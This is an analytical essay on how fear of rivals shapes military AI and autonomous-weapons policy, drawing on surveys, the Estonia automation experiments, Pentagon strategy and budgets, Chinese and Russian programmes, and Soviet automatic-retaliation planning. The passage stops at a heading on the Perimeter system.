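Public support for autonomous weapons may depend less on an enemy's hostility than on its technology. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, reports an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Some respondents read about using autonomous weapons against a terrorist group and others about using them against an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, the identity of the enemy made no significant difference. Information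 about the risk of hitting the wrong target had a similar effect in all four countries, and Chinese respondents were more supportive overall. The experiment didn't test whether support changes when the enemy has autonomous weapons, so it doesn't contradict the finding that a rival's programme raises support.

### Support for military AI in nine countries

For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate six military uses of AI were on a seven-point scale. The mildest use was analysing satellite images to find supply routes, and the most extreme was a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Respondents in every country rated the defence system least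 appropriate on average, but its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89.

People who distrusted particular rivals were not consistently more supportive of military AI, so the evidence that fear of those rivals drove support is weak. Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. People who distrusted Russia were slightly more supportive in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain. A difference of three points on the trust scale went with a difference of about 0.15 points in support, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Respondents' general view of AI mattered far more, with each extra point of belief in its benefits going with 0.45 points more support. Each extra point of hawkishness went with 0.17 points more.

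In a survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of its military use, contrary to the researchers' prediction. They suggest a security dilemma, in which people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it because they expect other armies to get it. But these respondents may just regard AI as important, and the results are consistent with both explanations. Respondents with more confidence in international rules were also more supportive of military AI, which is hard to explain by fear. The researchers had expected this group to feel less need for it.

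None of this evidence directly measures whether respondents perceive a gap. How much a respondent trusts China doesn't show how advanced they think its technology is. To find out how believing in a gap affects their views, researchers would have to ask respondents who is ahead, or change what they believe about it.

### How automation could make a nuclear threat believable

A state might automate its nuclear forces to frighten a rival into giving way. Threats against a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons are hard to believe, because carrying them out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that a state can still win a confrontation with such a country by taking steps that raise the risk of nuclear war and give up some of its own control. Political scientists compare this to chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.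 If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

Leaders can put missiles on high alert, stake their reputation on a public threat or let junior officers decide when to fire, but a person still has to choose to launch. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue that an automatic system goes further, because a computer would launch even if that were irrational, unless somebody programmed it not to. Their theory concerns threats made to gain something, such as territory, whereas the better-known defensive argument for automatic retaliation concerns surviving a disarming strike.

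More credible threats don't always get better results. Suppose a government thinks a nuclear strike would be four times as bad as abandoning an ally, and cares about nothing else. It will back down once it puts the chance of a strike above 25 per cent. If automation raises its estimate from 20 to 32 per cent, the threat works, but a rise from 40 to 52 per cent changes nothing, because the government would have backed down anyway.

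In this theory, a state could gain an advantage by being the first to automate its launch decisions. The race models offered no such advantage when applied to nuclear command. In a game of chicken, throwing out the steering wheel works only if the other driver can still steer, and if both drivers do it, they crash. A leader who expected a rival to automate might therefore hurry to do so first. Schwartz and Horowitz did not test this inference from the game. The leader would also have to value winning a crisis enough to accept the risk that a false alarm would start a nuclear war.

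The threat also depends on the rival believing that the system exists and is switched on. Software is hard to observe, and a leader who wants the advantage without the danger has good reason to bluff, as Khrushchev did about his missiles. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that a leader could make the claim more convincing by demonstrating the system or making public and private statements. They think the claim might have some effect as long as the rival believes it could be true.

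### The Estonia experiments

Schwartz and Horowitz tested the theory on two samples of British citizens and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine had ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still led Russia, and Russian forces had invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Putin had publicly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe at the first sign that NATO was using missiles or strike aircraft against his troops.

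In the non-automated version, Putin would make the final decision. In the automated version, a computer would make it instead, and Russian AI would launch a weapon if early-warning systems detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order, and the automated group also read that the system was switched on.

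Study 1 took place in September 2023 with 800 citizens. Study 2 followed in February 2024 with about 1,060 citizens. It dropped the sentences about who would make the final decision, because a real system might let people override it. Both studies showed each citizen only one version. Study 3, in October 2024, used Study 2's wording with 117 MPs. To get more information from so few people, the researchers showed every MP both versions, in random order.

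| Effect of automating the threat | Study 1: 800 citizens | Study 2: about 1,060 citizens | Study 3: 117 MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO strikes | up 12.3 points | up | no clear change, about 39% for both |
| Support for NATO strikes | down | down, but not significantly | down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | up more than 13 points | up | no clear change |

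In Study 1, 20 per cent of citizens strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 per cent when it was not. Even so, 42 to 47 per cent supported military action. Schwartz and Horowitz think Britain's promise to Estonia and a suspicion that Russia was bluffing explain much of this support.

The citizens' answers broadly fit the theory, although the effect on their willingness to fight was weaker with Study 2's milder wording. The MPs' answers fit it much less well. In the theory, people back down because automation makes a launch seem more likely, but the MPs became less willing to fight without thinking a launch any more likely.

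Schwartz and Horowitz offer two explanations. The first is that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and may have backed down to avoid the worst outcome. An estimate of 39 per cent already reflects uncertainty about whether Russia would launch, so this explanation requires MPs to dislike being unsure of the estimate itself, as many people do. The second is that MPs thought retreat would be easier to justify to voters if they could point to something as unusual as an automated launch system.

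The result could also be partly luck, since nine per cent of 117 MPs is only about ten people. The reported p-value is about 0.02, meaning that a difference this large would appear about 2 per cent of the time if automation had no effect. The researchers tested three outcomes, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below 0.017. The MPs could also see which detail differed between the versions, so they may have guessed what the researchers wanted. However, if they had answered to match, their estimates of nuclear use would probably have risen too.

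Respondents in all three studies also read as fact that the automated system was on. In a real crisis, a government would have to decide whether to believe this, and its doubt would matter a great deal.

### Why support for military spending did not rise

Before collecting data, Schwartz and Horowitz predicted that an automated threat would make people see Russia as more threatening, want more military spending and become more opposed to nuclear disarmament. In Study 1, none of these changed significantly. This null result is the paper's most important finding for anyone who expects automation by one state to set off a build-up by another.

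Schwartz and Horowitz think the scenario may have left little room for automation to change opinions. Russia had already invaded a NATO country and threatened to use nuclear weapons, so citizens in both groups saw it as a serious threat and few wanted to disarm. If 85 per cent of people already wanted more spending, for instance, automation could persuade at most the remaining 15 per cent. This ceiling effect is plausible, and researchers could test for it with a scenario in which a rival automates its launch system in peacetime and threatens nobody.

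Extra spending is also an odd response to the problem, because more tanks or ships wouldn't make a Russian computer less likely to misread a radar signal. A citizen could be very frightened of the computer and still see no reason to spend more. The survey didn't ask whether Britain should automate its own launch decisions, which would have tested more directly whether automation spreads. The researchers also left the spending question out of the MPs' survey for lack of space, so the null result comes from people who don't vote on defence budgets.

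The results of the American polls and the British experiment conflict less than they seem to. The polls compared support for building a kind of weapon with and without mention of a rival's programme to build it. Study 1 compared one nuclear threat with another and measured support for military spending in general. The British result shows that automation added no detectable support for military spending once people already felt seriously threatened, but it doesn't show that people ignore a rival's weapons.

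### Permission to build and permission to hurry

Most of these polls measure support for developing weapons, not for deploying them sooner. *2026 AI public opinion memo* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, reports that only 21 per cent of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons, while another 49 per cent wanted research without deployment. When a question mentioned enemies who might use such weapons, 71 per cent backed research even if the United States chose not to deploy them. The poll didn't test whether mentioning enemies would raise support for deployment.

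People are even less comfortable with using the weapons. Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries* asked about using lethal autonomous weapons in war without mentioning a rival. Twenty-four per cent of Americans were in favour and 52 per cent opposed. Support was 32 per cent in China, 41 per cent in Israel and 50 per cent in India.

Gallup came closest to asking about pace. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall reported that 80 per cent of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Only 9 per cent wanted the fastest possible development even if this meant weaker rules. The question was about AI in general and did not mention a rival, and mentioning one might reduce support for the rules. Still, a government that wanted to skip safety tests would start with very little public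 support.

Some evidence links public opinion to what politicians are willing to do. Schwartz and Horowitz cite experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use force when the public favoured it. They also cite an analysis of 162 paired experiments, which found that elites usually respond to new information the same way as the public. The MPs in their own study are a partial exception, since the citizens expected more launches and accidents from an automated system and the MPs did not.

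These politicians were all responding to hypothetical situations. An MP answering a survey faces no party whip, secret briefing or risk to constituents. Many of the decisions that set the pace of military AI also never reach voters. The Pentagon can update targeting software or waive a review without a public debate, so it may move quickly without public approval. It may also move slowly when the public would accept a faster pace, for instance because the software doesn't work. Public opinion probably matters more for large, visible programmes that a legislature has to fund, such as a new class of submarine.

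A better experiment would tell a random half of the respondents that a rival was ahead, then ask everyone whether to waive a safety test or remove human approval. The researchers could later tell some of that half that the claim was false and see whether their support for haste disappeared.

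## How fear of falling behind enters military AI policy

On 9 January 2026 the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's second name for the Department of Defense. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes it as one of three memos that the Pentagon issued that day to speed up its work on AI, data and innovation. The six-page strategy sets out both Hegseth's fear of falling behind rivals and the orders to staff that he bases on it.

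### From "speed wins" to monthly rankings

In the strategy, which the Department of War (2026) addressed to its senior leaders and commanders, Hegseth calls military AI a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "speed wins". He tells staff to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word to mean that a system does what the people responsible for it intend, while officials often use it to mean agreement between offices. On either reading, he is telling staff not to wait for perfect alignment before moving ahead.

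Most of the memo consists of deadlines and reporting rules. The Pentagon's central AI office must get new commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and meeting that deadline becomes a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The seven "pace-setting projects" include AI agents that help plan campaigns and carry out strikes, and software that turns intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Project leaders report every month, including on how fast they deploy, and had six months to give a first demonstration. Each service, command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three more projects, which the AI office ranks by speed and impact. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review.

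Hegseth also told staff to remove "blockers" in areas including testing and certification. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not a statute, but Hegseth did not say whether the board may waive it.

The 30-day rule sets the same deadline for every model. If a thorough test takes 45 days, either troops use the model for 15 days before the testers finish, or the testers cut their work by a third. This matters far more for a program that proposes targets than for one that drafts memos. The rankings add to the pressure because a manager who adds a test falls behind that same month, while the accident the test would have prevented might not have happened for years, if ever.

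Speed can also make software safer, since an old model may have faults that its successor lacks. Hegseth wants operators to send feedback within days and engineers to release fixes quickly. Much of the early use was also ordinary office work. GenAI.mil, a site that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, had more than 800,000 users about a month after its launch in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Quick fixes work for faults that appear in daily use, but they help less with faults that appear only when an enemy jams or deceives the system, because that may first happen in a war.

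### Fear of losing a lead

Hegseth writes that the military must build on the lead over its adversaries that it established in President Trump's first term, so he fears losing that lead. He names no rival state. GovCIO Media reads the memo as partly a response to China's military build-up, which is a reasonable guess about motives, but Hegseth gives no estimate of Chinese military AI and no date by which China might catch up. As evidence of speed, he cites how quickly American companies release new models.

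In the precipice model with public capabilities, a team that is far ahead can be more cautious than one that is barely ahead. Hegseth treats the lead as a reason to hurry. That makes sense if the lead is small or could vanish quickly. He may have classified reasons to think so, but he doesn't state in the public text how large the lead is or how long it might last.

Other parts of the government describe a lag. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained that the military was slow to buy innovative technology and to learn from modern battlefields. Both accounts can be right, since a country can have the best AI companies and a military that is slow to adopt new technology.

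### Limits that AI companies set

Hegseth also ordered the department to use models free of company policies that might limit lawful military uses. He gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, insisted on limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were too unreliable to run such weapons. According to *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, a commentary in The Cipher Brief, the impasse led the department to label certain American AI firms supply-chain risks.

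Urgency explains part of this dispute, since a department that wants every new model within 30 days has little patience for negotiating conditions with each supplier. But the contract clause appears under a heading that rejects "utopian idealism", and officials would object to a company vetoing lawful military uses even if the country had no rival. They can also point out that the law and the department's own rules already cover autonomous weapons.

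Hurrying also weakens the department's own position, because few companies make the newest models and excluding one leaves fewer. Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons rested partly on a claim about reliability, which military testers could have checked. An official who treats the limit only as an obstacle may ignore a useful warning from engineers who know the model well.

### What Replicator delivered

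The Pentagon's previous attempt to hurry, the Replicator initiative, began with fear of China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced it on 28 August 2023. The initiative aimed to field thousands of "attritable" drones, cheap enough to lose in combat, by August 2025. *Move Fast and Scale*, an account by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, gives the rapid advance of China's military as the main source of urgency. Hicks wanted the drones to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

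Her team saved time by running checks at the same time. Military commands, the Joint Staff and the services normally approve a requirement one after another, and choosing systems can then take one to two years. For Replicator, officials confirmed requirements together on secure calls. They held their first planning meeting in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first systems shortly before Christmas. By this account, every office still had a say. The waiver board of 2026 can remove a check altogether, which also saves time but loses whatever that check might have found. Hicks and Sherman helped run the programme, so their account is better evidence of how the method worked than of its success.

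Delivery was slower. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025) cites a former official as saying that the Pentagon had fielded only hundreds of drones by the deadline. The official is probably T.S. Allen, who directed the first phase of Replicator and left in the early summer of 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), he said his team had supplied hundreds of drones and suggested that thousands more were on contract.

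*Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline* (Maher, 2025) described the goal as procuring thousands of drones, whereas the Congressional Research Service described it as fielding them, so the programme may have met one version of the goal and missed the other. Allen also left before the deadline, so the final count may have been higher than his. The Pentagon's inspector general examined whether the first systems met the needs of American forces in the Pacific, but the resulting report, *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative's Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems' Ability* (Department of War Office of Inspector General, 2025), is classified.

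Fear of a future war thus sped up the selection of drones much more clearly than their delivery. A war already under way can do more to speed up delivery. Robert Gates, defence secretary during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, got tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to the troops, and Hicks and Sherman estimate that casualties in them were about 75 per cent lower than in Humvees. That programme had proven technology and an almost unlimited budget, whereas Replicator had about $500 million a year, which its planners first had to find in existing budgets.

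### From Replicator to a $54 billion request

The Trump administration kept most of Replicator's work but moved it to new organisations. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) absorbed the drone programme, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. In August 2025 Hegseth gave a new task force Replicator's second phase, which concerned defence against small drones. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) reports that the phase's first purchase was announced on 11 January 2026, more than 15 months after the phase was launched.

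| Fiscal year | Programme | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | Replicator | $500 million | $300 million sought from other programmes, $200 million appropriated |
| 2025 | Replicator | $500 million | requested |
| 2026 | DAWG | $226 million | received |
| 2027 | DAWG | $54.6 billion | requested |
| 2027 | DAWG | additional $3 billion | in the Senate committee's bill |

The request for 2027 was about 240 times the group's budget for 2026. But according to the breakdown in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026), only $16.9 billion of the main $53.6 billion would buy unmanned systems. Another $14.4 billion would pay for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics. The only line explicitly for autonomy, which funds systems that work together, is $4.5 billion, or about 8 per cent.

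In October 2026 Hegseth asked for roughly $50 billion to build millions of autonomous weapons. Oliverio described this as separate from the $53.6 billion, but MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* places the $53.6 billion inside the administration's request for funding through reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain spending pass the Senate with a simple majority. The two figures are therefore probably the same money.

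Most of that money now looks unlikely to arrive. House appropriators called the reliance on reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", and the Senate committee offered DAWG an extra $3 billion through the regular budget. In early December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, conceded that a large defence reconciliation bill would probably not pass, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. He hoped to find the money elsewhere. Still, the Senate's $3 billion is about 13 times what DAWG received for 2026. The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has said the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to keep buying drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*.

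Drone Dominance, a smaller programme that began in December 2025, may show results sooner. It is meant to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or just under $3,000 each. According to ExecutiveGov, the Army thought deliveries would reach the tens of thousands during 2026 and the hundreds of thousands by 2027. These are forecasts, as was Replicator's figure of thousands. Many of these drones may also need a pilot for every flight, so a large delivery would not by itself mean that people had handed decisions over to machines.

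Hegseth has meanwhile kept reorganising. In July 2026 he ordered a new manager for unmanned systems who would report directly to the Pentagon's leadership, according to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026). In September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which needs legislation from Congress. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets the command's first operations for October 2027. Its two signatories wrote that if Congress does not pass the legislation, the defence secretary can delegate the powers he already has, which makes urgency a reason to go ahead without the legislators who would normally decide.

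The reorganisation may still address a real problem. GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded in *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026) that the Navy has to fix its leadership and organisation to meet urgent needs for these systems. A new command could fix that, or it could cause another year of delay while people work out who is in charge.

### China's fears and programmes

China's 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading militaries. It warned of technological surprise and a growing gap between generations of technology, and accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority. That admission is compatible with Hegseth's claim of an American lead.

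China's leaders have also tied military modernisation to fixed dates. In 2020 the Communist Party added a goal for 2027, the PLA's hundredth anniversary, and in 2022 Xi Jinping called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The 2027 date doesn't depend on what rivals do, so if a Chinese system enters service that year, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it was scheduled out of fear of the United States or to meet the deadline.

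There is little evidence of what the PLA has deployed. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, it displayed uncrewed jets, large uncrewed submarines and robots for ground combat. Like the display of Bison bombers in 1955, the parade showed that the machines existed, but it didn't show how many units have them or how much the machines can do without an operator. A month later Reuters reported, citing patents and tender documents, that PLA bodies wanted systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it could not establish whether all the products had been built. The PLA contracts that CSET examined likewise show what was ordered, but not whether it resulted in a working system.

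The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, and Hegseth counts two decades of combat data among America's advantages. But China has a large and visible advantage in manufacturing. Hicks and Sherman write that DJI, a Chinese company, had gained near-total control of the market for small commercial drones and many of their parts. American officials are therefore right to worry about being behind in making small drones, but there is much less evidence that the United States is behind in the software that would let drones fight on their own.

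Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator within days of its launch that included a hologram of Hicks. The broadcast shows that the Chinese were paying attention, but researchers cannot tell whether Replicator sped up any Chinese programme without planning records that the PLA does not publish.

### Russia's programmes before and after 2022

Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Two years later his government published a national AI strategy that was mainly about the economy, research and training, so his remark is a poor guide to what the Russian military was doing. The Uran-9 combat vehicle, one of the military's best-known robots at the time, did badly in Syria in 2018. A Russian military researcher reported that operators repeatedly lost contact with it and that it could not fire reliably while moving.

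The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 gave Russia more pressing reasons to change. The defence ministry set up an AI department that year and later formed a separate branch for uncrewed systems. *USA näyttää perustavan uuden puolustushaaran*, a Finnish news story from Verkkouutiset, presents the Ukrainian and Russian organisations as models for the command the Pentagon wants. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence reported that a new Russian drone, the V2U, carried an American-made Nvidia computer and could look for targets on its own. An enemy that has the wreckage of a drone can identify the parts with some confidence but can't easily tell how well the software chooses targets.

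Russian units also got around jamming without AI, by flying drones that trail a long optical fibre. The fibre carries the pilot's commands, and radio jamming can't affect it. Soldiers who needed to hit targets right away had no reason to prefer a solution that used AI. This suggests that battlefield needs have driven much of the Russian effort, and that fear of losing an AI race has mattered less.

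American budget requests can still feed Russian fears. In April 2026 the Russian arms-trade centre ЦАМТО published *Пентагон запросил 54,6 млрд. долл. на разработку и производство автономных боевых систем*, a news item on the $54.6 billion DAWG request. It noted that most of the money would bypass the normal budget process and let the Pentagon speed up deployment sharply. A reader in Moscow who never saw the later votes would remember a figure about 18 times the extra money in the Senate committee's bill. The mysterious $70 billion estimate of Chinese AI spending misled people in Washington in much the same way.

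### Ukraine and other explanations for the timing

Governments may hurry for reasons other than a rival's lead. Each possible reason implies something different about when the pace should pick up.

| Explanation | When the pace should pick up | Closest match in the American record |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of a rival | After new evidence of the rival's progress | Stated reason for Replicator |
| Battlefield demand | After a weapon works in a war | Drone purchases and requests, 2023–2026 |
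| Commercial supply | After companies release better products | Language models for Pentagon staff, from December 2025 |
| Industry lobbying | Before budget and contract decisions, whatever the threat | No clear match |
| Domestic politics | After elections and before budget deadlines | Launch dates of Replicator and the 2026 strategy |

Fear of China was already strong in Washington by the late 2010s and has changed slowly since, so it can't by itself explain a 240-fold funding increase between the 2026 and 2027 budgets. It can, however, make officials more willing to act when something else changes.

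Fear of falling behind had also failed to produce results before. In the 2010s, while China was building up its forces, the US Navy planned a carrier-based drone that could operate in heavily defended areas, then scaled back its plans and ended up with a refuelling tanker. Hicks and Sherman write that people generally blamed cultural resistance in the Navy, but acknowledge that the decision may have been right.

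Battlefield demand is a good explanation for the drone programmes. Hicks announced Replicator 18 months after Russia's full-scale invasion, and officials said it drew on lessons from Ukraine, according to the Congressional Research Service. Task & Purpose links the American rush for small drones to Ukrainian and Israeli drone attacks launched from behind enemy lines, and cites an expert on how cheap Iranian drones had overwhelmed their targets. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth also cited a lesson from Ukraine, about the ability to adapt, when he presented his new command.

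The Pentagon's purchases also support this explanation. One of Replicator's confirmed weapons is the Switchblade 600, an attack drone that Ukraine has used. It flies about 40 kilometres, while the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. The Congressional Research Service asked whether Replicator's systems could work at the distances a Pacific war would involve. Another reported choice, the Dive-LD underwater drone, suits the Pacific better, so concern about China did affect some of the purchases.

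The Pentagon's LUCAS attack drone is a copy of Iran's Shahed, and it was first used in combat in March 2026, against Iran, according to Verkkouutiset. Iran had a useful kind of cheap weapon before the United States did, although few people think it leads the United States in military technology overall.

The war in Ukraine has some connection to fear of a rival, because it has shown American officials what they lack. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) judge that smaller wars are likely to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating new capabilities and spreading them. They do not judge how large this effect is. They also suggest that such wars may push states to deploy AI they cannot fully control, which they call the most speculative part of their argument.

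Commercial supply explains the January 2026 strategy better than fear of falling behind China does. The strategy's 30-day deadline for adopting a new model starts when an American company releases it, regardless of what the PLA is doing. If supply determines the pace of adoption, the Pentagon can be expected to adopt office tools first, because they need the least adaptation for military use. GenAI.mil, which provides such tools, was one of its earliest large projects.

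The influence of industry lobbying is harder to test. Anduril supplied drones for Replicator, and in September 2026 its co-founder, Palmer Luckey, became co-director of a Pentagon project on the future of warfare, alongside Elon Musk and the former politician Newt Gingrich. These appointments came months after the strategy and the budget request, so they can't have caused either, but they do mean that people who sell weapons will help decide which weapons the military needs. A better test of lobbying would compare companies' meetings with officials against successive drafts of the request.

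Domestic politics explains some of the timing. Hicks and Sherman write that the 2025 budget plan was the Biden administration's last major chance to push for autonomy, so Replicator had to start in 2023 to show results in time. Hegseth issued his strategy within a year of Trump's return to office. Party politics explains less of the overall direction, since the Trump administration kept Replicator's main approach while rejecting many of Biden's other policies.

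Politics has also held back funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee, like the administration, described China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a growing threat, but it offered DAWG a small fraction of the requested funding. The committee wanted steady annual funding and distrusted large one-time payments. People who share a fear can therefore still disagree widely about how much to spend and how soon.

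The American record suggests that the war in Ukraine largely determined which weapons the Pentagon wanted, and that commercial releases of language models largely determined when it adopted them. Fear of China made both easier to justify. This judgement rests on a handful of dates, and several causes acted at once. Researchers could learn more by studying countries that watched the war but have no powerful rival. If those countries bought drones as quickly as the United States did, fear of a rival probably did little to speed up purchases.

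### Whether this is an arms race

Hegseth uses the phrase "AI arms race" in his strategy. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had argued against the phrase in CNAS's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). In his view, AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, with uses in every industry, rather than a weapon like a missile. Countries may well race to adopt it across their economies, as Britain and Germany did when they industrialised early and grew more powerful. But he thought military competition in AI did not meet the traditional definition of an arms race, which usually means rivals building up their forces unusually fast in response to each other.

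The 2027 request weakens part of Scharre's case, because a 240-fold budget increase in one year is unusual and he was writing before anyone had proposed one. But $53.6 billion is less than 4 per cent of the $1.45 trillion the administration wanted for defence, and Congress seems unlikely to grant most of it. The definition also requires each side to be responding to the other, and the timing of the American programmes suggests that they are responding at least as much to Ukraine and commercial AI.

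Scharre warns that if states believe they are in a race, whether or not they are, they may cut corners on testing and field systems that cause accidents.

Hegseth's rankings could have this effect even if no rival did anything. A Pentagon project manager competes with other American managers for money and attention, and falls in the rankings by taking extra time to test. Even if China stopped all its military AI work, that pressure would last until somebody changed the rules. In Richardson's equations, this kind of pressure belongs in the constant g, which leads a country to arm regardless of what weapons its rival has.

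To find out whether safety has fallen, researchers would need to know which requirements the Barrier Removal Board has waived, which tests have been shortened and what went wrong afterwards. An order to hurry may also have less effect than its supporters or critics expect. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published six months after the strategy, found that the Pentagon still struggled to deliver technology quickly and that some of its most expensive programmes were delaying milestones. It suggested that requiring mature technologies could speed up delivery. If that is right, a programme that skips proving its technology may end up slower as well as less safe.

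## Fear of a disarming strike and automatic nuclear retaliation

Governments buy most military AI to gain an advantage, but an automatic retaliation system only protects the second-strike capability that nuclear states already claim to have. A government has reason to consider one if it believes a rival can carry out a disarming strike or soon will be able to. Many Soviet leaders came to believe this in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and their engineers built a system for ordering retaliation after the leaders were dead. Former Soviet officers have contradicted each other about how much of the decision to retaliate a machine would have made.

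### Ways to make sure of retaliation

An attacker can prevent retaliation by destroying the other side's weapons or by killing everyone who can order their use. If the weapons would not survive, the other side has to launch them before the attacker's warheads land. If the weapons would survive but the leaders would not, another person or a machine has to give the order. A dead hand helps only in the second case, because it cannot retaliate if the missiles have been destroyed.

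A short warning time makes both dangers worse. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, records a 1992 interview in which Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described the timing of a Soviet launch. Satellites could detect American ICBMs about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders waited for radar to confirm the missiles' course, about 14 minutes before the first explosion. If the leaders then took ten minutes to decide, Soviet missiles would launch with less than three minutes to spare, because sending the order took 13 seconds and the missiles needed a minute to get ready. With only eight minutes' warning, the leaders would still be deciding when the first American missile landed.

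A state in this position can plan to launch on warning, which leaves the decision with its leaders but risks a war over a false alarm. It can instead delegate authority to officers, who could wait for actual explosions before firing. The leaders must then trust those officers not to launch by mistake or on their own initiative, which a government that fears a coup may be unwilling to do. A third option is to delegate to a machine. This removes the risk that officers will mutiny or lose their nerve, but the machine applies its rules even in situations its designers did not foresee.

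*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) predicted that the states least sure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack would be the most tempted by risky automation. A faster or more automatic system brings a risk of accidents and little benefit to a state that is confident it can retaliate. A state that expects to lose its forces or its command has more to gain, so it should tolerate more risk.

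They expect the same fear to affect how states set their warning systems. If a state's submarines would survive an attack, its officers can demand strong evidence before they raise the alarm, because the state could still retaliate if they missed the first minutes. A state that could lose its ability to retaliate in those minutes has to worry more about missing a real attack, and will accept more false alarms.

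### What Soviet leaders feared

This argument depends on how vulnerable a state believes it is, and that belief can be wrong. NATO began deploying the American Pershing II missile in West Germany in late 1983. In a declassified review, *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that by Soviet calculations the missile probably cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. New radars and satellites had recently raised the warning of an American ICBM attack from about 13 minutes to about 30. Warsaw Pact sources credited the Pershing II with a range of 2,500 kilometres, but its actual range was 1,800, too short to reach Moscow from its planned sites.

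Vitalii Kataev, a former defence official of the Communist Party's Central Committee, told Hines and colleagues that the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, so the leaders in Moscow were the only possible targets. A 700-kilometre overestimate of the missiles' range thus made a regional weapon look like one for killing the Soviet leadership.

Other Soviet fears had a firmer basis. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board noted that the Soviet Union kept no bombers ready for immediate take-off and had only 15 to 18 per cent of its missile submarines on patrol or on their way there. Spies in the US Navy had also told the Soviets how well the Americans could track those submarines. The Soviet Union had to rely on its silo-based missiles to compensate, and it could launch about 95 per cent of them within several minutes. American simulations suggested that after a surprise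 attack the Soviet Union could deliver only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its military objectives required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads could still devastate the United States, but a planner comparing that number with the war plan would see a shortfall of three quarters.

Soviet leaders were a weak point in nuclear command even without an attack. No more than three politicians could authorise nuclear use, and three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board said the arsenal would probably "sit by, helpless" if the leaders failed to act. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff, publicly raised the question of crisis leadership three times in these years. The board thought he may have been hinting that the General Staff should receive some launch authority in advance.

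### How Perimeter worked

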